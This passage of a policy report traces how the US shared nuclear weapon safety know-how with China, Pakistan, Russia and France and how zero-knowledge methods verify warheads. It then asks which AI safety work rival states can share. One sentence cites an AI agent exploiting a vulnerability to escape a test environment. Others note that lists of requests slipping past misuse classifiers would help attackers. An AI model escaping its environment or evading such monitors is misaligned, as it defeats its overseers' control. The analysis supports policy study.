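Hecker's account of the 1990s partly supports Ding's theory and partly complicates it. In May 1994 he and his Los Alamos colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy arguing for cooperation. They had concluded that China built its weapons mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through careful handling rather than warhead design. They also guessed that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs. After visiting Chinese weapons institutes that October, Hecker recommended starting with general scientific research, which he considered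 the best way to build trust. He also listed weapons safety, in which his Chinese hosts had expressed particular interest, among the early subjects.

The State Department, however, limited the first phase to non-proliferation and safeguards for nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised the contacts. The American laboratories brought in more of their civilian counterparts, the Chinese did the same, and Los Alamos lost touch with the weapons scientists it had got to know. The programme still held five major workshops in two years and, in June 1998, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to protect and account for nuclear materials. Los Alamos hoped that work in wider fields would build enough trust to discuss the safety and security of weapons later.

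It never got that far. A U.S. House committee under Christopher Cox, formed in 1998 to investigate the transfer of missile and space technology, widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. CRS's *China*, a briefing for Congress, describes the controversy that became public in early 1999, which was partly about whether the government had handled the security problems well. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged a separate assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China, because those contacts might be valuable for safety. According to Hecker, Washington ignored this advice. The Chinese government broke off all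 contact with the American laboratories for several years.

Starting in 2004, Hecker tried to restart the programme. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement in Washington on the word "legal" but never on "beneficial".

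Contact continued outside the weapons laboratories. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and built on long relationships between scientists. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, held another expert meeting near Beijing in July 2026, although rivalry between the US and Chinese governments had derailed official work on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). These exchanges covered subjects such as terrorism and the protection of nuclear materials. As far as the public record shows, the United States has not shared a permissive action link (PAL) with China, despite four decades of acquaintance between the two countries' scientists.

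### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Officials in Washington began debating whether to share security techniques with Pakistan soon after it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. They debated it again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made the prospect of terrorists getting a Pakistani warhead much more alarming. Most of what the public knows about their decision comes from one New York Times report by David Sanger and William Broad, published in November 2007 and examined a few weeks later by the journalism review CJR (2007). The report's sources were current and former officials describing a highly classified programme, so the details deserve some caution.

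The Bush administration spent almost $100 million over six years helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* describes the help as training and equipment, worth about one per cent of all American assistance to Pakistan in that period. Equipment for guarding a site works outside the weapon, so the supplier does not need to know what is in the warhead, and the recipient learns nothing about American warheads from using the equipment.

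The administration did not share PALs. Arms Control Wonk (2007), an arms control blog, quotes the reasons given in the Times report. There were legal restrictions, and although many government experts favoured making the offer, some officials feared that it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The same fear had kept the Clinton administration from sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn their weapons off. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, also reported these mutual suspicions.

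The fear of a kill switch shows how much sharing a complex device depends on trust. To confirm that an American lock was harmless, Pakistani engineers would have had to understand it so thoroughly that they learned what Washington wanted to protect. American engineers could not have fitted the lock properly without learning about the Pakistani warhead. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) repeats the Times's account of a debate over whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal critical details of its arsenal had undercut even the help it accepted.

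Pakistan could still use the public concept. Its officials have since said that their weapons have coded controls that Pakistan designed. If so, the concept was enough to build some kind of lock, though outsiders cannot judge how well it would resist a determined thief.

### Law and politics

A simpler explanation for the refusals is that the U.S. Atomic Energy Act restricts what officials may tell foreigners about the design and use of nuclear weapons. Officials could say they had no choice in the cases of China and Pakistan.

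The Act was also in force in 1962, when McNaughton gave his speech, and in the 1990s, when the United States began its exchange with Russia. It allows the government to share information in certain ways, such as by declassifying it or signing an agreement with the other country. Officials who wanted to help China or Pakistan would have had to use one of these ways, and the Act does not explain why nobody did. Part of the reason may be that a general concept is much easier to declassify than the details of a lock deep inside a warhead. If so, the law and Ding's theory would both lead us to expect the same outcomes, and these cases provide little evidence for favoring one explanation over the other.

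The explanation based on the NPT is easier to check. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire them. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and China had done so in October 1964. Helping China with a lock would not have transferred a weapon, and the ban on assistance did not cover help to nuclear-weapon states. The reason the Department of Energy gave Agnew therefore looks weak. The United States also treated China and Russia differently, although they had the same status under the treaty.

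Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons three decades after the deadline, so it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The legal objection is much stronger here because Article I prohibits assisting such a state "in any way" to make or acquire weapons. A lawyer could answer that a lock on an existing weapon does not help anyone make or acquire one, but a cautious official might reasonably be unwilling to rely on that answer.

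Domestic politics clearly ended the laboratory programme with China in 1999, but it explains the earlier decisions less well. The refusal that Agnew brought back came soon after the United States and China had established full diplomatic relations, when they were cooperating against the Soviet Union. The disclosure to the Soviet Union came soon after it and the United States had nearly gone to war. If good relations mattered most, one would expect the opposite.

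Politics can also limit technical cooperation, which Ding's theory can easily obscure. In Hecker's account, the Chinese and American scientists wanted to work on weapons safety, but officials in Washington kept the programme away from it. Hecker agrees with Ding that specialists need to build trust before they can discuss sensitive devices. But if politicians decide how much technical cooperation takes place, weak cooperation is partly a result of the same political distrust that leads a government to withhold the device. An official who wanted to share a complex safeguard would first need enough political support to keep the necessary technical cooperation going for years.

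### Could a better lock make things worse?

A government may also refuse because of what the recipient would do with the device. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, has objected that better locks may encourage riskier deployment. A government that does not trust its own officers may keep its warheads in guarded storage, perhaps apart from the missiles. Once it has good locks, it may feel able to send complete weapons out to the forces. RAND reports that American policymakers feared greater control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk.

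Whether the risk rises depends on which of the two effects is larger. Suppose a lock makes it ten times less likely that someone will use a given deployed weapon without permission. If the government then deploys five times as many weapons, the risk of unauthorised use falls by half, but if it deploys twenty times as many, the risk doubles. A lock also doesn't prevent some other dangers of high readiness, such as a leader giving a valid order because of a false warning.

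The reply to Feaver is that governments decide how ready to keep their weapons mainly by how much they fear a surprise attack. A country that is going to deploy its weapons anyway is safer with locks, and withholding the locks will not keep the weapons in storage. This argument is persuasive for a country that has already deployed its weapons, but less so for one that is still deciding. The American experience gives Feaver some support, since PALs made it easier for the United States to keep its weapons at European bases that had worried Congress.

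Readiness might also explain part of the pattern in Ding's cases. In the 1990s Russia kept many of its weapons ready for launch, while outside experts generally believed that China and Pakistan kept their warheads apart from their missiles. So Russia, the country that received complex help, was also the one where better locks were least likely to change how weapons were deployed. RAND's account suggests that this mattered to officials in Pakistan's case, but nothing in Hecker's account suggests the same for China.

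### What four cases can show

Ding's cases show that a government can share a protective concept with an enemy it deeply distrusts. They also show officials worrying about the risks his theory predicts they would worry about, such as giving away weapon designs and receiving a lock with a hidden switch in it. These worries are better evidence for the theory than the pattern in the table alone, because they come from the reasons people gave at the time or soon afterwards.

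The pattern could have several causes. The United States was the giver in all four cases, so they are weak evidence of how Russia or China would behave. PALs became more complex over the years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of complexity from everything else that changed after 1963. China and Pakistan share a cell of the table, but both also have younger and smaller arsenals than Russia. Only one case, Russia in the 1990s, combines a complex technology with strong technical cooperation. If it succeeded because of something particular to that time and place, such as American alarm about the collapse of the Soviet Union, the cases provide little other evidence that cooperation made the difference.

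We would have strong evidence against the theory if a country shared a complex device with a rival whose specialists it hardly knew, or if there were several refusals to share one after years of close work on weapons safety. American and Chinese scientists have long known each other, but their case doesn't quite count as a refusal because the US government never let them discuss such devices.

Ding classifies technologies as simple or complex, but the same lock may be simple for a country with long experience of building warheads and complex for one with much less. China still asked Agnew for help with the coded lock some twenty years after McNaughton had described it in public. Its weapons scientists may have wanted one of the later, more complex locks, or they may have found even a simple lock hard to fit to their own weapons. By Hecker's count, China conducted only 45 nuclear tests before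 it signed the test ban treaty in 1996, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States.

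## How have rival scientists shared safety know-how without revealing designs?

In the 1990s American and Russian weapons specialists met regularly to discuss how to keep warheads safe without revealing their designs. By then, they and others had worked out several ways to do this. Specialists could answer only yes or no, agree beforehand which facts they could mention, let the other side build its own equipment, or use an instrument that reports a single fact. Some of these methods pass on skill, while others only confirm that something is true.

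### Negative guidance

Negative guidance means telling another party whether its approach is on the right track without supplying a design. The best-known case involves two allies, the United States and France. In *The Covert French Connection* (1989), based on interviews with more than 100 former officials, the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the United States had secretly helped France with its missiles and warheads. To get around the Atomic Energy Act, American officials let the French describe what they were doing or planning, then told them whether it was a step in the right direction. History News Network likens this to twenty questions.

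In late August 1973 Robert Galley, the French defence minister, discussed the idea with Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Galley wanted help with the trigger for the French warhead. Kissinger said that the Americans could "critique what you are doing" and point out a wrong approach. Neither man thought this needed the consent of Congress, since the French would only be choosing between options they already had.

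It is less certain that American scientists ever gave such answers about warheads. Burr (2011) published declassified records of the talks in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*. According to the commentary in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a joint edition of the same records, Ullman was essentially right, but the documents stop in 1975 and do not show that anyone had approved negative guidance on warhead design. The proposal was dormant by the end of 1974, and in 1975 Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told the French that the Act was an obstacle.

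Approval may have come later. Ullman thought the collaboration was probably most intense under President Carter, who took office in 1977. In 1989 the White House confirmed sharing some weapons information with France since 1972 but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Tertrais adds in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing mentioned negative guidance in his 1991 memoirs.

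A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a series of them can reveal a design. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one design from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The answers matter to a weapons programme because they save work. Suppose a laboratory has eight candidate designs, only one of which works, and needs a year to build and test each. Finding the right one by trying them in random order would take four and a half years on average. Three truthful answers would identify it before the laboratory had built anything.

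The laboratory would still have to think of eight sensible candidates and be able to build the one that works. France could do this, since it had tested its first bomb in 1960. Negative guidance helps skilled people decide where to apply their skills, but it doesn't teach those skills. It can also help them persist through repeated failures, much as the Glasgow physicists kept working on their sapphire because they believed the Russian figure.

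A country that asks about a trigger also reveals what its designers are working on and where they are stuck. American officials agreed to separate talks with France on nuclear safety partly because they expected to learn more about the French arsenal.

It is also hard for experts to keep a conversation to one-word answers. A scientist may hesitate before answering or look surprised, and a good questioner will notice. Ullman's sources had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists, once permitted to talk, told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner.

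### Agreeing on the limits beforehand

One approach is to decide, before specialists meet, what they may discuss. In November 1971 the State Department sent out instructions for the safety talks with France. As the Wilson Center describes them, the instructions allowed the Americans to explain the principles of PALs but not their details. The Americans also could not disclose weapon designs or another legal category of secrets, which included information on safety and storage. This left them little they could say about safety, but a document written a few weeks later suggests that officials had found a loophole for some of those details.

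Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American PALs, issued guidance in 1986 on which facts about the locks were unclassified. With guidance like this, an engineer at a conference does not have to decide on the spot whether a harmless-sounding question is safe to answer, because people with time to think and access to the related secrets have already decided.

Written limits also prevent an engineer from giving something away by refusing to answer. Suppose a visitor asks whether a lock has a certain weakness. If the engineer says no whenever the true answer is no and otherwise declines to comment, the visitor can infer that declining means yes. A rule against discussing the subject at all prevents this, but only if the engineer follows it even when a harmless answer would reassure the visitor.

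The main weakness of such a list is that readers can combine facts. Reviewers may rightly judge two facts harmless separately but overlook what a reader could work out from both, especially a reader who already knows a third. A list also doesn't teach anyone how to build a lock, but it makes it easier for governments to allow meetings where specialists might learn from one another.

Russian officials set similar limits. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), the Russian weapons designer Arkady Brish recalls that when Americans invited him to lecture in the United States, his minister, Viktor Mikhailov, told him he could explain broad approaches but not details. Olga Vorontsova, of the weapons laboratory at Sarov, describes three categories of information: what the two sides could never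 exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could see, and what anyone in the world could have. Most of the later work on warhead safety fell into the second category, so the specialists could be far more specific than in public, but both governments had to trust them not to pass the information on.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet specialists had first practised this kind of work in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 the two governments had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but could not agree on how to check the size of an explosion. In August and September 1988 each government let the other's specialists measure an explosion at its own test site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

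One technique for measuring an explosion's yield, the hydrodynamic method, uses cables buried near the explosion to record how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock. The Soviet side pointed out that the cables could also pick up electromagnetic interference from which the Americans might learn something sensitive. Evgeny Avrorin, of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, recalls that his side at first found it difficult to explain this worry, because a clear explanation would itself have disclosed something secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the electromagnetic pulse, which the yield measurement did not need.

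The Soviet specialists did not have to say what the secret was for the filter to protect it. Both sides only had to agree on what the yield measurement required, and they could then remove everything else.

Avrorin considers the trust that grew between the two sides the most important result of the experiment. Paul White of Los Alamos says that some of the people who met in 1993 to discuss warhead safety already knew one another from the experiment. Rodion Voznyuk, also of Snezhinsk, remembers thinking it was a one-off whose importance would fade. The interviewers collected these memories more than twenty years later, from people who had gone on to work together, so the interviewees may remember one project as leading more directly to the next than it did. The problem with the cables is better evidence, because it is a specific case of two rivals learning to discuss a secret that one of them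 could not describe.

### Helping the other side build its own

The Soviet Union collapsed three years later, and Russia inherited its warheads. When technical talks began in 1992, the details of the inventory were still extremely sensitive. According to the Stimson Center, the first help Russia accepted was armoured blankets to protect warheads. The blankets stay outside the weapon, as does the guarding equipment that Pakistan later accepted.

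In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked to discuss problems that might slow the dismantling of warheads. The American government was slow to respond. Sandia set aside a million dollars from its weapons programme for joint work, and with the State Department's permission the three American weapons laboratories began holding workshops on safety. At the first, in Ekaterinburg in July 1993, about 30 Russians greeted six Americans with a cry of "Colleagues!" By the end of September the two sides had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in all. The specialists had been working together for well over a year when the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994.

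The clearest example of sharing without revealing designs was work on systems for monitoring warheads in their containers. VNIIA, the Moscow institute that most resembles Sandia, supplied a system called AMIS and tested Sandia's system, T-1, in Moscow, while Sandia tested AMIS. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA says both systems worked in the tests and did much the same job. In a further project, TOBOS (from the Russian for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems"), Russian specialists tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, vehicles and trains at a Defence Ministry research centre in St Petersburg. As far as Sviridov knows, this was the only work under the agreement that actively involved both countries' military agencies as well as their laboratories.

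Ding reports that the specialists on TOBOS shared general concepts, visited sites and helped each other with troubleshooting, but withheld computer code, performance data and the limitations of their systems. A user needs to know when a monitoring system will fail, but a thief could exploit the same information. Because the Russians were building their own system, they could find its weak points through their own tests and keep them secret. With a finished American system, they would have had to ask Sandia about its limitations, without knowing whether the answer was complete.

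Building one's own version of a system takes longer than buying one, but the builders learn to repair and change it. Testing another laboratory's working system also gives engineers some of what visitors got from seeing a working TEA laser. They can see which problems the other side took seriously and ask why it solved one in a particular way. An engineer who helps another laboratory with a fault can suggest where to look without explaining how the same fault appeared in their own system.

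Sometimes one side did hand over a complete technique. At a workshop on dismantling warheads, held in Sarov in June 2000, specialists from the Livermore laboratory described a way to remove high explosive stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift". John Ruminer, who led the American delegation, says his group left confident that Russian safety procedures were as rigorous as American ones and involved equally onerous paperwork.

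Some of the work produced documents or equipment that reduced the need for contact. Afanasiev's *On International Cooperation in Nuclear Weapons Safety* lists, among the Sarov laboratory's projects, a book on the safety of nuclear weapons in Russia that the U.S. Department of Defense paid for. Sandia and the Sarov laboratory developed remote monitoring for stored nuclear material, partly to reduce intrusive visits, according to *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration*. Remote sensors can show that nobody has opened a container, but they don't replace the help an engineer gets from a visiting colleague.

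No public measurement shows how much safer any of this made Russian warheads. Sviridov says the Russian Defence Ministry later introduced some of the tested technologies at its own facilities, which suggests it found them useful. Most of the other evidence comes from people who ran the projects and were proud of them. There is stronger evidence that rivals can do such work without giving away designs, because security officials on both sides watched for leaks and still let the work continue for years.

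### Why the exchanges with Russia lapsed

The exchange ended gradually, and accounts differ on when. Ding writes that it ran until 2007. Participants in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable say the agreement expired in 2005, new projects had stopped by 2006, and the laboratories finished the remaining work by 2009.

Several Sandia engineers blame a loss of focus. When the governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added warhead dismantlement in a deliberately ambiguous sentence. Money for arms control and monitoring followed, and more laboratories joined, including some that did not work on weapons. The new subjects were also harder to discuss in general terms. Voznyuk says that specialists verifying that a warhead has been dismantled soon have to discuss specifics, and that the authorities rejected this work.

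Legal and financial problems also hindered the cooperation. By 2003 both the funding and the list of permitted subjects were shrinking. In 2006 the American side proposed extra documents on liability and intellectual property, and while the two sides argued over them, nobody had a legal basis for signing new contracts. Meanwhile, Russia needed the money less. VNIIA's director, Yuri Barmakov, admits that curiosity and "materialistic interest" first drew his institute in, and says that by the time its finances had improved and its interests had turned to the scientific problems, the Americans were already doing less.

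The way the two governments ran their joint programmes also discouraged the people whose skill they needed. A committee of American and Russian experts heard from Russian scientists who had little or no say in defining projects, according to the National Research Council's *Scientific and Technical Cooperation* (2005). American scientists found their assignments "numbingly bureaucratic" and left as soon as they could. Such turnover is especially damaging when an exchange depends on personal trust.

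Worsening relations between Washington and Moscow probably made these problems harder to fix. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia says Russia's security service had hardened its attitude over what it saw as "nuclear tourism" and exploitation. But politics alone is a poor explanation, because wider cooperation on nuclear security outlasted the warhead exchange by several years. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* dates the end of joint work on warhead security to 2013, when a new agreement left out the Russian Defence Ministry. Russia declined further American help with nuclear security after 2014, the year the conflict in Ukraine began.

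Vorontsova thinks the programme largely achieved its aims from the 1990s and showed that sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship". This may be a little generous, since relations in the mid-1990s were much friendlier than in 1988 or 2014. Although the specialists could cooperate without political friendship, they still needed officials willing to renew the agreement.

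### Measurements that answer one question

Workshops could not solve the problem of verifying that a warhead is being dismantled. A country that promises to take one apart has to convince inspectors that the object in the container is a warhead and not a dummy. Measuring its radiation could settle this, but might also reveal much about the design.

An information barrier is equipment that hides a measurement from the inspector. A detector inside a sealed box measures the object. A computer in the box compares the result with an agreed threshold, or with a stored measurement of a genuine warhead, and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees.

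Both sides have to trust the box. The inspector may suspect that a box built by the host will show green for anything, while the host may suspect that one built by the inspector will store the raw measurement for later. Each side can examine the electronics beforehand, but proving that a chip has no hidden function is very hard. The Pakistanis had a similar worry that an American lock might contain a kill switch. White says that American and Russian laboratories held dozens of workshops and other projects on checking dismantlement after 2000, but that the two governments never used the results in practice.

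An inspector could see a thousand green lights without learning any of the skills that the Livermore and Sarov engineers could teach one another, such as how to keep a warhead from exploding in a fire. This is an advantage for verification, because if the box works, the inspector's government learns only that the object is a warhead.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret measurement. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their method, the inspector sends neutrons through an object onto a set of detectors, whose counts would normally form a rough shadow picture of what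 is inside. But before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with just enough counts to cancel out the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce.

A toy case with two detectors shows the arithmetic:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from the secret item | 300 | 700 |
| Host's preload | 700 | 300 |
| Final reading for a matching item | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Counts from a substitute | 400 | 600 |
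| Final reading for the substitute | 1,100 | 900 |

Both sides know in advance that a genuine item should read 1,000 on every detector. If it does, the inspector learns that the item matches but learns nothing about the 300 and the 700, as long as the inspector hasn't read the preloads beforehand. A substitute reads 1,100 and 900. These readings reveal how the substitute differs from the real item, so the host has a reason to present a genuine item and line it up carefully.

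The host could still cheat by matching the preload to the substitute. Preloads of 600 and 400 would bring the substitute's counts to 1,000 on both detectors. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a reference item that both sides accept as genuine and asks the host for two preloaded sets of detectors. The inspector then randomly assigns one set to each item.

An honest host loads both sets with 700 and 300, so it doesn't matter which set the inspector pairs with which item. A cheating host has to load one set with 700 and 300 for the reference item and the other with 600 and 400 for the substitute, and hope that the inspector pairs them as planned. If the inspector swaps them, the readings are 900 and 1,100 for the reference item and 1,100 and 900 for the substitute. Because the inspector chooses at random, the cheat works half the time. If the test is repeated with fresh preloads and a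 new random choice each time, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to one in 32 after five rounds and one in 1,024 after ten.

Real counts also vary by chance. For an expected count of 1,000, the typical variation (one standard deviation) is about 32, the square root of 1,000. A reading of 1,100 is therefore roughly three standard deviations too high, which is suspicious but not conclusive. With ten times as many neutrons, the expected count would be 10,000 and the typical variation 100, so the same 10% excess would be 1,000, or ten standard deviations.

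The preloads have to vary by chance in the same way. If the host always loaded exactly 700 and 300, only the counts from the item would vary, by about 17 on detector A and 26 on detector B. An inspector who repeated the test often enough could infer the secret counts from the difference in scatter. When the preloads vary too, both totals scatter as any count of 1,000 would.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico (2016) then built a version, which they describe in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons struck them. The preload was bubbles already in the detector, so the count did not depend on electronics that one side might have tampered with. They tested the system on arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads,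 and it could confirm that two arrangements were the same without revealing what they were.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a related method in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. The method is sensitive to particular isotopes, meaning atoms of the same element with different masses. This matters because a dummy can have a convincing shape but be made of the wrong material. The researchers shone high-energy X-rays through each object and then onto a foil whose exact composition the host would keep secret. The foil scrambles the signal in the same way for every object, so the inspector can still compare two of them. The researchers could tell a stand-in for a genuine warhead from a stand-in for a fake in a realistic measuring time.

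These experiments support the physics, but the stand-ins were much simpler than warheads, and the experimenters had no reason to cheat. In a real inspection, the host would look for any way to pass off a substitute, and the inspector for any signal that revealed something about the design. The inspection would also need a reference warhead that the inspector believed was genuine. A comparison shows only that two objects match, so a host who supplied a dummy as the reference could pass every test by presenting identical dummies. The inspector might take the reference from a randomly chosen missile that the host has deployed, since a country would be reluctant to arm its own missiles with dummies.

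The chosen warhead must be tracked from then on. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) proposes giving each warhead a "passport" that records its movements, and using a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof about digital data, to check the records of the equipment that transports and handles the warhead.

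## Which AI safety knowledge can be shared in general terms?

American and Russian weapons specialists took years to find out which subjects they could safely discuss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) tries to sort AI subjects in advance. It describes the dangers of rival states cooperating on technical safety research, then assesses how far each danger applies to four areas of that research.

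Cooperation, defined broadly, includes both coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they agree on a goal and pursue it separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did when they declared shared aims for AI at Seoul in 2024. Parties collaborate when they do the work together, as the British and American AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model. The difference matters for tacit knowledge because parties who only coordinate can exchange documents, while those who collaborate see how the other side works.

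### Four risks of working with a rival

Safety research can make AI systems more capable as a side effect. If both sides can use the results, everyone's systems may improve, including in dangerous ways, and a state that wanted such abilities only for itself would count this as a loss. A leading state also has reason to fear that its rival will gain more from a joint project than it does, either from the results or from access to people and equipment.

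Cooperation can also expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to it. A hostile partner may also use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will run.

Officials in the PAL cases would have recognised the last two worries. The worry about capabilities was less prominent in those debates, because a coded lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

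### Verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate fairly safely on verification mechanisms and protocols, and that infrastructure and evaluations are harder.

A verification mechanism checks a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The developer already knows the answer, so the check should not improve the system. One paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector who visits a data centre to confirm how much computing power it has may also notice its security systems. A partner could also build a flaw into the mechanism to cheat later. The paper suggests developing such mechanisms in the open and paying people who find flaws.

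Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as rules for reporting accidents. Rivals who write one together mostly set down what both already know, so neither reveals much to the other. The main danger is political, because states and companies have sometimes used international standards bodies to promote rules that favour them.

Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. A shared computing cluster would allow experiments on very large models, but a partner could also use it to build something harmful. General software for running tests carries less risk, because states can share a framework like Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, without revealing what they test for.

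Evaluations are harder to share because testers must draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction is useful to testers, and developers have since built it into some of their systems. A state that shares its elicitation techniques may therefore help a rival improve its own models. Developers who want a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a precise test of that ability to measure their progress. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by working on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

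These judgements rest on argument rather than measurement, and the paper does not claim that its list of risks is complete. Its authors all worked at Western institutions, so the list may miss dangers that a Chinese researcher would think of first. The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation. A government cannot decide which exchanges to pursue from a ranking by risk alone, because it might reasonably accept a risky exchange that could prevent a catastrophe and skip a harmless one that would achieve nothing.

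### Six kinds of safety work

The four areas are too broad for someone deciding what to say at a meeting. Ding explained the nuclear cases by how much tacit knowledge a device required and how closely engineers had to integrate it with the weapon. For AI, the counterpart of integration is how closely a method is tied to company or government secrets. The table shows ratings of six kinds of safety work for both tacit knowledge and ties to secrets. The ratings are judgements, and some have stronger published support than others.

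| Safety work | How much is tacit? | How closely is it tied to secrets? | What rivals can share in general terms | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions | Little | Loosely, although a report of a real incident may reveal a lot | The definition, a scale of seriousness and rules for reporting | Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition; RAND recommends incident reporting as a subject |
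| Capability thresholds in safety frameworks | Little in the wording, more in judging whether a model has crossed one | Loosely, unless the threshold describes particular steps towards a weapon | Almost everything | Bucknall and colleagues and RAND both propose thresholds as a subject |
| Filtering of hazardous training data | A moderate amount | Closely | The idea and evidence of how well it works | Indirect: *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* on choosing training data; Bucknall and colleagues on checking which data a developer used |
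| Dangerous-capability evaluations with elicitation | A great deal | Very closely | Reasons for testing, rules for acting on results, and general testing software | Bucknall and colleagues warn about elicitation; RAND warns that tests can help train the ability |
| Misuse classifiers | A moderate amount | Closely | The idea and some methods for comparing classifiers | Partial: Bucknall and colleagues on testing monitoring systems |
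| Protection of model weights | A moderate amount | Very closely | Standards, but not the measures at a particular site | Bucknall and colleagues make the same division |

Rivals can publicly discuss how to define an incident. The United States might even learn more from China than it teaches, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, as RAND pointed out in January 2025. Reports on real incidents are more sensitive, because a company may have to describe a vulnerability to explain how an AI agent used it to escape from a test environment.

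Companies already publish capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and in China several leading developers have signed voluntary safety commitments released by a think-tank under the industry ministry. A capability threshold states what a company will do if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that gives a beginner significant help towards a biological weapon. Two developers could agree on that wording and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model, because deciding how much help is significant takes expert judgement, like that of Collins's master baker.

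Filtering means removing hazardous documents before training so that the model never learns from them. The idea is easy to explain, but a crude filter also removes ordinary biology that a useful model needs, and deciding what to remove probably takes experience. Sharing a finished filter is risky because someone could use it to collect hazardous documents. Even a list of the topics it covers might create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A rival might ask for proof that a developer had filtered its data, rather than for the filter itself. Bucknall and colleagues mention research on confirming whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset, but a rival would also want confirmation that the hazardous data was left out.

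Dangerous-capability evaluations are the closest of the six to the later PALs. Testers need expert questions and a way to grade the answers, and they must recognise when a low score reflects their own poor prompting. The questions may also draw on what a government knows about weapons or weaknesses in computer networks. According to RAND, a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to do so. Visitors learning to run the tests would see much of this.

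A misuse classifier is a program that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and flags or blocks anything that looks dangerous. Setting one up takes more judgement than this description suggests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests will be dangerous. People who run such a service learn which flags deserve attention and how strict the classifier can be before ordinary users give up.

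Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could test monitoring and control systems together with less risk than testing models together directly. This is probably right for a general benchmark, but a detailed list of the requests that get past a particular company's classifier is riskier to share because it tells an attacker what to try.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues want each company to keep its security measures confidential but see room for common standards. Countries have done this with cryptography, agreeing on international standards while keeping their own secure systems.

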